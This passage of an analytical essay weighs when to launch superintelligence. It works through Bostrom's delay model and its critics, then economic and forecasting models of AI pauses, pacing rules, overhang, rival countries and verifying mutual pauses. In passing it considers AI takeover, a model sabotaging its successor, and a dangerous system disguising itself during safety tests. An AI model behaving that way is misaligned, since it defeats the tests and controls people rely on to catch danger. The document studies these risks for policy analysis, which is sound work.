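*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p*₀ is the starting risk. With *r* = 0.1, the formula gives 9.45 years. His table gives 9.4 because he defines 10% progress as a 10% fall in risk over each full year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5%. The risk at launch is 18.6% on his definition.

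In this example, launching at the best date still carries almost one chance in five of killing everybody. Waiting longer would lower that risk, but more people would die in the meantime, and 21% of those alive at the start have already died by the best date. Waiting until then raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900. A twenty-year wait gives about 807 years, and any wait of up to about 27 years is better than launching at once. Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions and a 50% initial risk should therefore prefer a delay of twice the ideal length to no delay.

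Waiting is harder to justify when the risk is lower. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the median AI researcher's estimate of 10% is already below the stopping point, so even a short wait does more harm than good. To justify any wait at that estimate, safety research would have to reduce the risk by about 20% a year. At the upper-quartile estimate of 25%, about 7% a year would be enough.

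One commenter worried that the wait would never end. If people always have 40 years left and the best choice is to wait three years, next year the best choice will be to wait three years again. But the rule for when to stop waiting depends on the level of risk, not the date, so people next year will be closer to the same stopping point as long as safety research keeps reducing the risk.

### Fast and slow safety research

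Bostrom finds that very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting gains half a percentage point from lower risk but loses more than one because people die in the meantime. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it at first, but after 1.7 years the risk is down to about 1% and waiting longer gains little. Progress between these extremes justifies the longest waits. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait at any constant rate is at most about 9.6 years, reached when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

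In Bostrom's model, a lack of progress in safety research is a reason to stop building AI only if the risk is extremely high, which weakens a common argument for a pause. At a risk of 99%, the best choice is never to launch if there is no safety progress, and to wait 35.5 years if progress is 1% a year. Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard disaster as almost certain, can therefore use the model to support their very long ban. The model doesn't support a ban for someone who thinks the risk is 50% and safety research is hopeless, unless they also value future years differently or care about people not yet born.

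### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far, living through the year 3000 has counted as much as living through next year. Many people care less about things simply because they happen later. If they discount each year by 3%, the 1,400 years shrink to about 33, and the 40 years to about 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 44%, rather than 97%.

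Bostrom adds two further changes. One is to make life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The other is to make people risk-averse. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even with $10,000 added. To represent this, he uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a lifespan multiplies its value by only about 1.67. His tables give these best waits for a starting risk of 50%:

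| Yearly fall in risk | Counting years only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
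| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Each column includes the changes from the columns before it. Discounting lengthens the wait because it makes the distant reward count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. But if life after the launch would be far better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the good years to start sooner.

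When safety research is fast, the choice of column hardly affects the best launch date. When it is slow, the best date ranges from immediately to decades away, depending on how much people value years of life that nobody has yet experienced. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. This conclusion is firm only if research reduces the risk by at least several per cent a year, and nobody has measured the rate.

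### Speed first, then a short pause

Safety research will probably advance at an uneven rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system in confinement and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

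In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. A starting risk of 50% drops to 35% in the first 3.6 months and to 26% by the end of the following year. The best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. It is also 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, but 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. The best pause often ends when the rate drops, because the gain from waiting longer suddenly falls below the loss.

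Bostrom then supposes that AGI is five years away, that the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime, and that people can choose to reach AGI sooner. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which puts the launch 3.7 years earlier than the default. As many people die during a year of waiting before AGI as during a year of waiting after it, but the earlier year reduces the risk less. With a starting risk of 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years later than the default.

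Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A commenter calls it the "Tokyo Drift strategy", comparing it to driving towards the edge of a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last possible second. A real weakness of the strategy is that people must recognise when they have reached AGI and be able to stop there. A company with rivals a few months behind may be unable to pause for 1.3 years. The rates of 70% and 25% are also assumptions. If the windfall is small, there is much less reason to hurry through the earlier years, and people who hurried would discover this only after building the dangerous system.

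The argument is still a challenge to anyone who wants to slow AI down now. If an extra month of safety research is worth much more later, using up political support on an early pause could be a mistake. Bostrom lists this among several ways a pause could backfire. A supporter of an early slowdown can reply that AI is already close enough to AGI for the windfall to have begun, or that institutions need years of preparation before they can stop anything. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

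### Launching on the results of tests

Because nobody will know the risk in practice, Bostrom adds a model in which the true risk when AGI arrives could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so it passes one time in five if the risk is 80% and nine times in ten if the risk is 10%. Two passes in a row are about twenty times as likely at the lower risk (81% against 4%). The tests are much worse at distinguishing a risk of 10% from one of 20%.

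With tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to evidence rather than a fixed date. In the scenario with the 70% burst, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster research in the later years, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.23 and slightly raises the risk. Testing leaves people better off in both scenarios because they launch earlier when the system looks safe and later when it doesn't.

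This suggests that campaigners should care as much about the conditions for ending a pause as about its length. It also assumes that a dangerous system can't disguise itself during a test, and that the people in charge will wait if the result is bad. Bostrom acknowledges that they might not wait, and calls this problem crucial to the value of testing.

### The cost of a year's wait

Bostrom's model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. This gets the average remaining lifespan of 40 years right, but it puts the deaths too early. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. In the model, 22% of people die during a ten-year wait, compared with about 8% at the present death rate.

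The difference matters because the stopping rule depends on how many people die during the next year. At a death rate of 0.8%, someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects it to fall by 10% a year gains about one percentage point by waiting a year and loses about 0.6, so waiting is worthwhile after all. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so this advantage won't last forever. If the rate had risen to 1.2% a year by the time of the launch, the best launch date in the example that started at 50% risk would be after 16 years instead of nine and a half, when the risk had fallen to about 10%. Bostrom's simplification therefore makes early launches look better than they are, even to someone who accepts the rest of the model.

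Better medicine would further reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safety research with the same risk of death they now face in less than ten. In the scenario with the 70% burst and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if, at the start of the pause, mortality falls to the level he expects after a successful launch. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, it grows to 14.9 years.

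A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity research is, although he admits that one could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied that this research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as one more reason to pause late, after such AI exists. Weaker AI could also raise mortality by helping people make biological weapons or start wars. More people would then die during each year of waiting, and the best pause would be shorter.

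### How good the good outcome has to be

Several commenters thought that the 1,400 years decided everything, and one claimed that a million years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. That is true of the choice between now and never, but the best date is less sensitive. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year, the formulas give:

| Years of life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never | Best risk at launch | Best wait |
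|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 6.7% | 20.1 years |
| 80 | 50% | 10% | 16.1 years |
| 200 | 80% | 16% | 11.4 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 19.4% | 9.5 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 20% | 9.2 years |

Even the prospect of immortality hardly shortens the wait, because someone who expects a vast reward also has more to lose from a failed launch. Modest benefits lengthen it a great deal, so the case for haste depends on AI nearly abolishing ageing. In this example, someone who expects AI to add twenty or forty years to people's lives, which would still be an extraordinary medical achievement, should want to wait 16 to 20 years.

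It also matters who gets the medicine. If only one person in ten does, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, and launching now is still better on average than never launching if the risk of death is below 77%. But nine people in ten would face a risk of up to 77% and gain nothing. The average doesn't show this, and Bostrom says that who benefits, as opposed to when, is outside the scope of his paper.

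Another commenter objected that some outcomes are worse than death. The people who control a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and life-extending medicine could prolong their misery. A small chance of such an outcome can outweigh a much larger chance of death. If a launch had a 5% chance of giving people 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good, the expected loss would equal 70 years of ordinary life, more than they would lose by dying.

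### Whose preferences count

The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom strongly influenced his thinking about AI and that he finds Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects that it judges outcomes by people's well-being rather than by what they want. Häggström thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse, and he can't accept the paternalism of saying they misunderstand their own interests when the decision could kill everyone. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

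Kulveit, the critic of technological determinism, similarly argues in the LessWrong comments that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The model's planner counts only years and quality of life and decides for everyone, whereas in the surgery comparison the patient decides whether to have the operation.

Bostrom answers that analysing an operation can help a patient decide without making the decision for them. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible morality, and so worth working out separately, but he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He answers the concern about children by pointing out that people also love their parents and grandparents, who gain most from an early launch. This is a fair reply about living relatives, but it doesn't address the wish that humanity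 should continue, which he leaves for future work. Häggström calls the stated limits "a kind of deniability clause" because they let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that others may still act on.

Even a weak concern for future generations, which Bostrom's model leaves out, makes his short waits much longer. One commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months for a purely self-interested person and 11 years for someone willing to make this sacrifice. The longer wait lowers their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008, which is still 25 times what people have now. Across all of Bostrom's main cases, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years, and often by ten to twenty. If people would give up half of their life expectancy,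 every delay was at least 28 years.

Another commenter drew a strange implication from Bostrom's footnote saying that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would approve of the first launch, though it is arguably better than the second because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress.

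The commenters also disagreed about what governments value. One pointed to rules about climate change and nuclear waste, some of which cover risks centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive now and often leave debts to the next generation. Both are right, but governments can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

### The impersonal case for a longer wait

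Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for putting safety before speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy people in the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses an enormous amount of good. But, as in Ord's calculation, the risk of extinction matters far more than the delay. Utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should therefore try to maximise the chance that humanity ever gets there, even if it takes much longer. Bostrom adds that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of this conclusion. His later model suggests that the modification is large.

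On the impersonal view, individual deaths during the wait hardly affect the best date. The main cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, which is a state hazard, a danger that accrues for each month spent at a given level of capability. The launch itself is a step hazard, a danger that comes with a gain in capability however long the gain takes. Bostrom cites a simple model of this trade-off by Binder (2021), in which the wait should end when safety is improving no faster, in proportion, than the background danger. If *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and safety means the chance that a launch goes well, the condition is

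*rp* = *h*(1 − *p*)

If the risk again starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year, the best time to launch depends on *h*. If *h* is 0.1%, it is after 39 years, when the risk has fallen to 1%. If *h* is 1%, it is after 17 years, when the risk has fallen to 9%. Both waits are finite, though longer than the nine and a half years that Bostrom's person-affecting model gives.

### Would AI successors matter?

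The impersonal argument assumes that an AI catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's value. Matthew Barnett denies this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and perhaps spread through the universe. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but if the successors' lives were worth as much as human lives, the vast future that Bostrom wanted to protect would still happen.

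If so, the decision again depends mainly on people alive now, and Barnett accepts that this can sometimes favour delay. He would delay AI by a year to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to reduce it by one point. Bostrom's stopping rule supports both judgements, since a one-year delay never has to reduce the risk by more than about 2.4 points to be worthwhile, while a ten-year delay has to reduce it by far more than one. Barnett's support for acceleration therefore rests mostly on his estimates. He thinks the risk is very low and delay would barely reduce it, because aircraft, cars and anaesthetics became safer through use rather than pauses. That comparison is weaker for a danger that might kill everyone the first time, since nobody would be left to learn from the accident.

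Commenters disputed the claim about successors. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might misuse AI to make a biological weapon before AI could look after itself. The power stations would then fail, leaving no successors. Dylan Richardson argued that AI minds might be much stranger than ours, perhaps with only brief flashes of experience, and might never build anything like a civilisation. Barnett thinks that sufficiently sophisticated machines would matter morally whatever they were made of. He may be right, but his argument also depends on such machines being the ones that take over.

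David Denkenberger objected more generally that replacement would not matter in the long run only if the AI future and the human future were equal in value to within less than one part in a billion. He considered this extremely unlikely, whichever future is better. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now may not keep humans in control for billions of years. If they will eventually lose control anyway, prevention gains only a period that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger answered that this argument holds only if the eventual loss is certain. Even if the loss were 99% likely, the remaining 1% chance of such an enormous future would still outweigh everything else.

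Even if AI's arrival is inevitable, human loss of control may not be, and Barnett's reply depends on that loss. Denkenberger's arithmetic is correct, but relying on it means letting a tiny probability of an immense gain override the interests of everyone alive. The arithmetic also doesn't establish that delay makes the better future more likely. If AI successors would live better lives than humans, the same reasoning would support letting them take over. The impersonal case for delay is strong for someone who believes that a future under human control would be better and that waiting makes it more likely to last. For someone who doesn't believe both, the impersonal argument could support either delay or speed.

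### Growth, adoption and learning

Economists have asked similar questions about AI that makes people richer. Bostrom summarises a model from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which a planner can run a growth-boosting AI for as long as they like, at a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

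A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the best time to stop AI depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. Suppose a year of life is worth six times annual consumption today. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a planner should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. The planner stops sooner in the second case because extra consumption loses value faster, relative to staying alive, as people get richer.

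Jones finds that the planner should accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because people are then risking their lives to live longer instead of to get richer.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how quickly society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the harms. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later, because waiting brings information and some mistakes are hard to undo. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause will adopt the technology too quickly.

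Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study adaptive speed limits, which a regulator can loosen or tighten depending on how reassuring the evidence is. Like Bostrom's tests, these limits avoid having to choose a date years in advance, when nobody knows how fast safety research will go. They require a regulator that can judge the evidence correctly and compliance from every developer close to the frontier.

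## Models of a slowdown with a rival close behind

Bostrom's planner decides for the whole world when to launch superintelligence. When a real company or government waits, its rivals may keep going, and it keeps running its existing AI systems, which may also be dangerous. Economists and forecasters have recently built models of both problems.

### Danger per month and danger per step

The models distinguish state hazard, which builds up with time, from step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) credits the distinction to Bostrom and gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state hazard, because the risk adds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. An AI system that might act against its developers' intentions also creates state hazard, since each month in use gives it another chance to do so. Step hazard comes from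 training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows.

If *H* is the sum of all these hazards, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI in use adds 0.02 to *H* each month, and that the climb to superhuman AI adds 0.30 in total, however long it takes. If the climb takes 18 months, *H* is 0.66 and the risk is 48%. If it takes 30 months, *H* is 0.90 and the risk is 59%, so slowing down raises the risk. For the longer climb to be safer than the shorter one, researchers would have to learn enough to reduce its *H* by more than about 27%.

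Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a general version. Leaving aside safety research, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the total hazard as

*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*) × *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*

Here *F* is the level of capability, *h* is the monthly hazard of having AI at that level, *t*′ is the number of months spent per unit of capability, and *k* is the hazard of each unit gained. A slower pace increases the first term, the state hazard, and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so any benefit has to come from what people learn or build in the extra time.

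Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same distinction to defend technological progress. If dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation isn't safe. Growth brings protective technologies sooner and makes people richer, and so willing to pay more for safety. The growth rate with the lowest total risk is therefore typically positive and may be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that running the same risky experiments earlier doesn't change the total step hazard unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

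This is a good argument against permanent stagnation. Like Ord's result, though, it concerns technology as a whole, so it is weaker against slowing only AI for a few years. In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accepted that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous. Either condition could apply when a company skips safety tests because a rival is close behind.

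### Four ways to pace AI companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, contains four rules that the US government could impose on AI companies:

1. A temporary pause on improving the most capable models. Companies could use all their compute, meaning their chips and data centres, to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute for other purposes, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish.
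3. A ban on using new models for AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. A limit on the risk that each company may create, for example 1% a month, with independent assessors to estimate it.

The AI Futures Project would start with the pause because it is the simplest, then adopt either the compute shares or the ban on new models, and work towards the risk limit. Publication matters for the compute shares because regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would have to share the improvement with its competitors.

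The AI Futures Project presents the proposal's worked example as highly uncertain. It covers the "takeoff", the period from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk assessments would reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China take the lead.

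Limiting each company to a 1% risk of catastrophe a month still permits an enormous total risk. Three companies at the limit would produce a 42% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. If the limit itself stretched the takeoff to 30 months, that chance would rise to 60%. A monthly limit therefore needs to be combined with a limit on total risk.

### The productivity of safety research

Gan turns this example into a model. At full speed, a company puts 50% of its compute into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up the research. Capability therefore takes 15 months to rise halfway and only three more to rise the rest of the way, and three-quarters of the danger arises in those last three months.

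Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan estimates the size of this reduction by taking the AI Futures Project's guess that risk assessments would reduce the danger from 75% to 40%, and treating it as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. On that assumption, a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger, and a year removes about 64%.

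So the most important number in the model is based on a guess about one policy that Gan applies to another. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but he doesn't say how much it reduces the risk. Bostrom's main example assumed that it removes 10% of the danger a year. If a year of research removed only 10% of later danger, Gan's 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to about 72%, instead of to 40%.

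The 75% is also a judgement, and it is far above the median researcher's estimate of 10%. If the risk at full speed is 10% and safety research works as well as Gan assumes, the pause reduces the risk to about 4%. Under Bostrom's stopping condition, that reduction of six percentage points easily justifies waiting a year, but research that removed only a tenth of the risk in a year would not. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore disagree about a pause just because they differ on how much safety research would reduce it.

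### Why early months are worth more than late ones

In Gan's model, the hazard that a company saves by pausing for another month is

*m* × *A* − *w*

Here *A* is all the hazard still to come, *m* is the share of it that a month's safety research removes, and *w* is the monthly hazard of the AI already in use. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's, except that waiting costs lives through dangerous AI rather than through age and disease. At the start of the takeoff, a month saves

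0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

A pause becomes less worthwhile later in the takeoff, because there is less danger left to prevent and the AI in use is more dangerous to keep running. It stops being worthwhile at month 14.8 if the company gives all its compute to customers, and at month 15.9 if it keeps the usual 5% for safety research. If the company moves the compute for capability research into safety research, a pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. After that, waiting adds more danger than the research removes. But Gan assumes the company can't withdraw its latest model and go back to a safer one. The AI Futures Project thinks companies should do that if they catch a model trying to sabotage its successor, and doing so would make a late pause much less dangerous.

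Bostrom advised hurrying to AGI and pausing there, because safety research is more productive on the real system. Gan tests a version of this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the beginning to month 9.2. But starting at once is almost as good, leaving a risk of 30% instead of 27%. With only one of the two assumptions, delaying the pause gains almost nothing.

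This is weaker evidence for slowing down immediately than it appears. The takeoff in Gan's model begins when AI can do all of a company's coding, which may already be close to the point where Bostrom would stop. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing would be good from then on, but its members disagree about whether starting sooner would clearly be good or make little difference. They would also rather gain time late in the takeoff, when AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that delaying late in the takeoff can be worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if the danger continues after the takeoff.

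### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan uses a model to suggest an unusual kind of slowdown. The company puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original full-speed development schedule a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the company can put the rest into safety research. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

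The 8% risk applies if safety research is 0.69 times as productive as in Gan's main estimate. That is the lowest productivity at which this policy keeps the monthly risk below about 1.6% per company throughout. At the main estimate, the 8% falls to 2%. If productivity is below 0.57 times the main estimate, no policy can both stay within the monthly limit and finish within a year of the original date.

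The 13% loss understates the burden on a business. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, and few companies could survive that long without customers unless a government paid them. The five-year loss is modest only because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. If safety research is as productive as the main estimate assumes, a gentler version also leaves an 8% risk and loses only 4.1% of five-year services. In that version, the company spends 7.5 months on safety research alone and then gives customers 39% of its compute. Gan also tries a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18. The full version then loses 43% of five-year services, because customers wait four years.

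### Overhang

Chips and methods may accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The replay policy avoids this by putting the additional compute into safety research, but somebody has to stop the company from using it to catch up. If the company goes back to spending half its compute on capability, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only 5.2 months.

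This burst of speed lowers the risk in Gan's model. Even if nobody learns anything during the pause, the risk falls by 4.7 percentage points, because the company waits while its AI is fairly safe and then moves quickly through the dangerous levels. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, when the AI in use is already too dangerous.

The result assumes that doubling the speed of training doubles the step hazard per month and halves the number of months. If the monthly hazard grows faster than the speed, a rapid restart adds danger, a possibility that Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise. Gan identifies this as the worry about overhang. The worry seems realistic, because people need time to notice problems and respond.

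The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and worries most about an international agreement collapsing. It proposes that countries be able to destroy one another's compute if that happens. Limiting how many new chips AI companies can install during the pause would be less drastic. Unused compute is a good reason to plan how a pause will end, but it is a reason not to pause only if nobody can control the restart.

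### When the leader pauses alone

One objection to a country slowing down alone is that China, or another rival, will build AI anyway. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Much of China's progress depends on leakage from the United States. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If the United States stopped, China would have progressively less to copy.

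Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower of this kind to the model. It starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from leakage. Once the leader stops, it needs 12 months to catch up. The probabilities of a catastrophe caused by either country's AI are:

| What the two countries do | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff, if both keep going to the end |
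|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% | 79% |

In the shorter takeoff, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly lower than when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, because a leader pausing alone uses up its entire lead after 12 months and has to restart at once. In the longer takeoff, pauses remove less of the risk, and a lone pause works best if it starts at month 14.8.

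The first two columns make the very generous assumption that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other's. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, as in the last column, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. But if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety advances, a lone pause leaves a risk of 47%. A country that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research with its rival.

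Rules that make one country's AI safer can increase the total risk. In the model, a monthly risk limit reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in the takeoff, so the follower catches up when both have very dangerous AI. Restricting AI research to older models has the same problem and raises the total risk to 87%. Limiting research to fixed shares of compute works better because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff. With 5% for capability research and 25% for safety research, the total risk is 41%.

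This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's preference for a risk limit. But in Gan's version, the company meets the limit by slowing down and moving the spare compute into safety research. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to use safer designs and monitor their AI more closely, which could reduce the risk while giving up less of the lead.

Better security would give the leader more time. Halving the leakage rate allows it to pause for 15.2 months and reduces the risk from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, for example by restricting chips, reduces the risk only to 24%. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown combined with better security could even increase the American lead, since China can steal what American companies build in a hurry.

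The objection about China is stronger if China can do more of its own research than Gan assumes. In the model, the follower's own research is worth what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute, which seems very low for a country only months behind. A follower that kept pace without copying would catch up in 6 months, and one that also had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The leader could still usefully pause, but for much less time. China's progress is therefore a reason to limit a unilateral pause and guard against theft.

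### Is AI an arms race?

All this assumes that the follower will race regardless, but Grace questions whether racing would be in its interest. In her model of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player with more weapons takes the other's 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

AI may be different because building it could destroy everyone. Grace first supposes that building means certain doom, which costs each player 10 units, and then that the chance of doom is 50%. The payoffs to one player, with a row added for the median researcher's 10%, are:

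| Chance of doom if anyone builds | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the other builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 10% | +7 | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% ("suicide race") | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

At a 50% chance of doom, each player should do whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0 and building is worth −1. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and holding back is worth −10. Two players who trust each other can therefore both stop, since neither would gain by building alone. With these payoffs, AI is an arms race if the chance of doom is below 45%, and if it is above 90%, nobody should build it.

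On the median researcher's estimate, then, AI is an arms race. But Grace scores extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, a player whose rival holds back gains nothing by building once the chance of doom reaches 8%. A player whose rival builds should still build up to 90%, because the game assumes a second builder adds no danger. That assumption is probably wrong, since two rushed projects can fail in more ways than one project can. If the chance of doom is 20% with one builder and 40% with two, and extinction is ten times as bad as losing, holding back is better even when the rival builds.

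Grace also describes a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. She assumes that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, that the opponent is racing, and that full investment in safety reduces the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero. The player should still put all its effort into safety, because half of that work also protects the opponent's AI. Grace admits that her models are flawed, and other plausible numbers favour racing. But her more modest claim, that the case for racing isn't obvious, seems right.

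She notes that a government that wants to slow down but fears its rival gives that rival an opportunity. If the United States holds back from regulation only because of China, China can propose a mutual slowdown and expect agreement. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk depends on technology and also on market structure, resources and institutions, some of which governments can change.

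### A mutual pause and the verification clock

In modelling an agreement between governments, Gan assumes they are in an arms race. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other pauses, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. Each country therefore wants to cheat unless inspectors are likely enough to catch it while its rival still has time to respond. In these payoffs, control over the future is worth four times everything else a country gains by surviving, and Gan says no evidence supports the figures. Governments that care less about control would reach an agreement more easily.

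Inspectors don't have to be very good at first to deter cheating. If a cheater has a 32% chance of being caught in time, its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The pause has a time limit because chips keep accumulating during it. Both countries stop improving their AI, so the gap between them stays the same, but each gains compute it could use to restart in secret. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of the pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the necessary inspections cost more than the countries gain by cooperating.

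This date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
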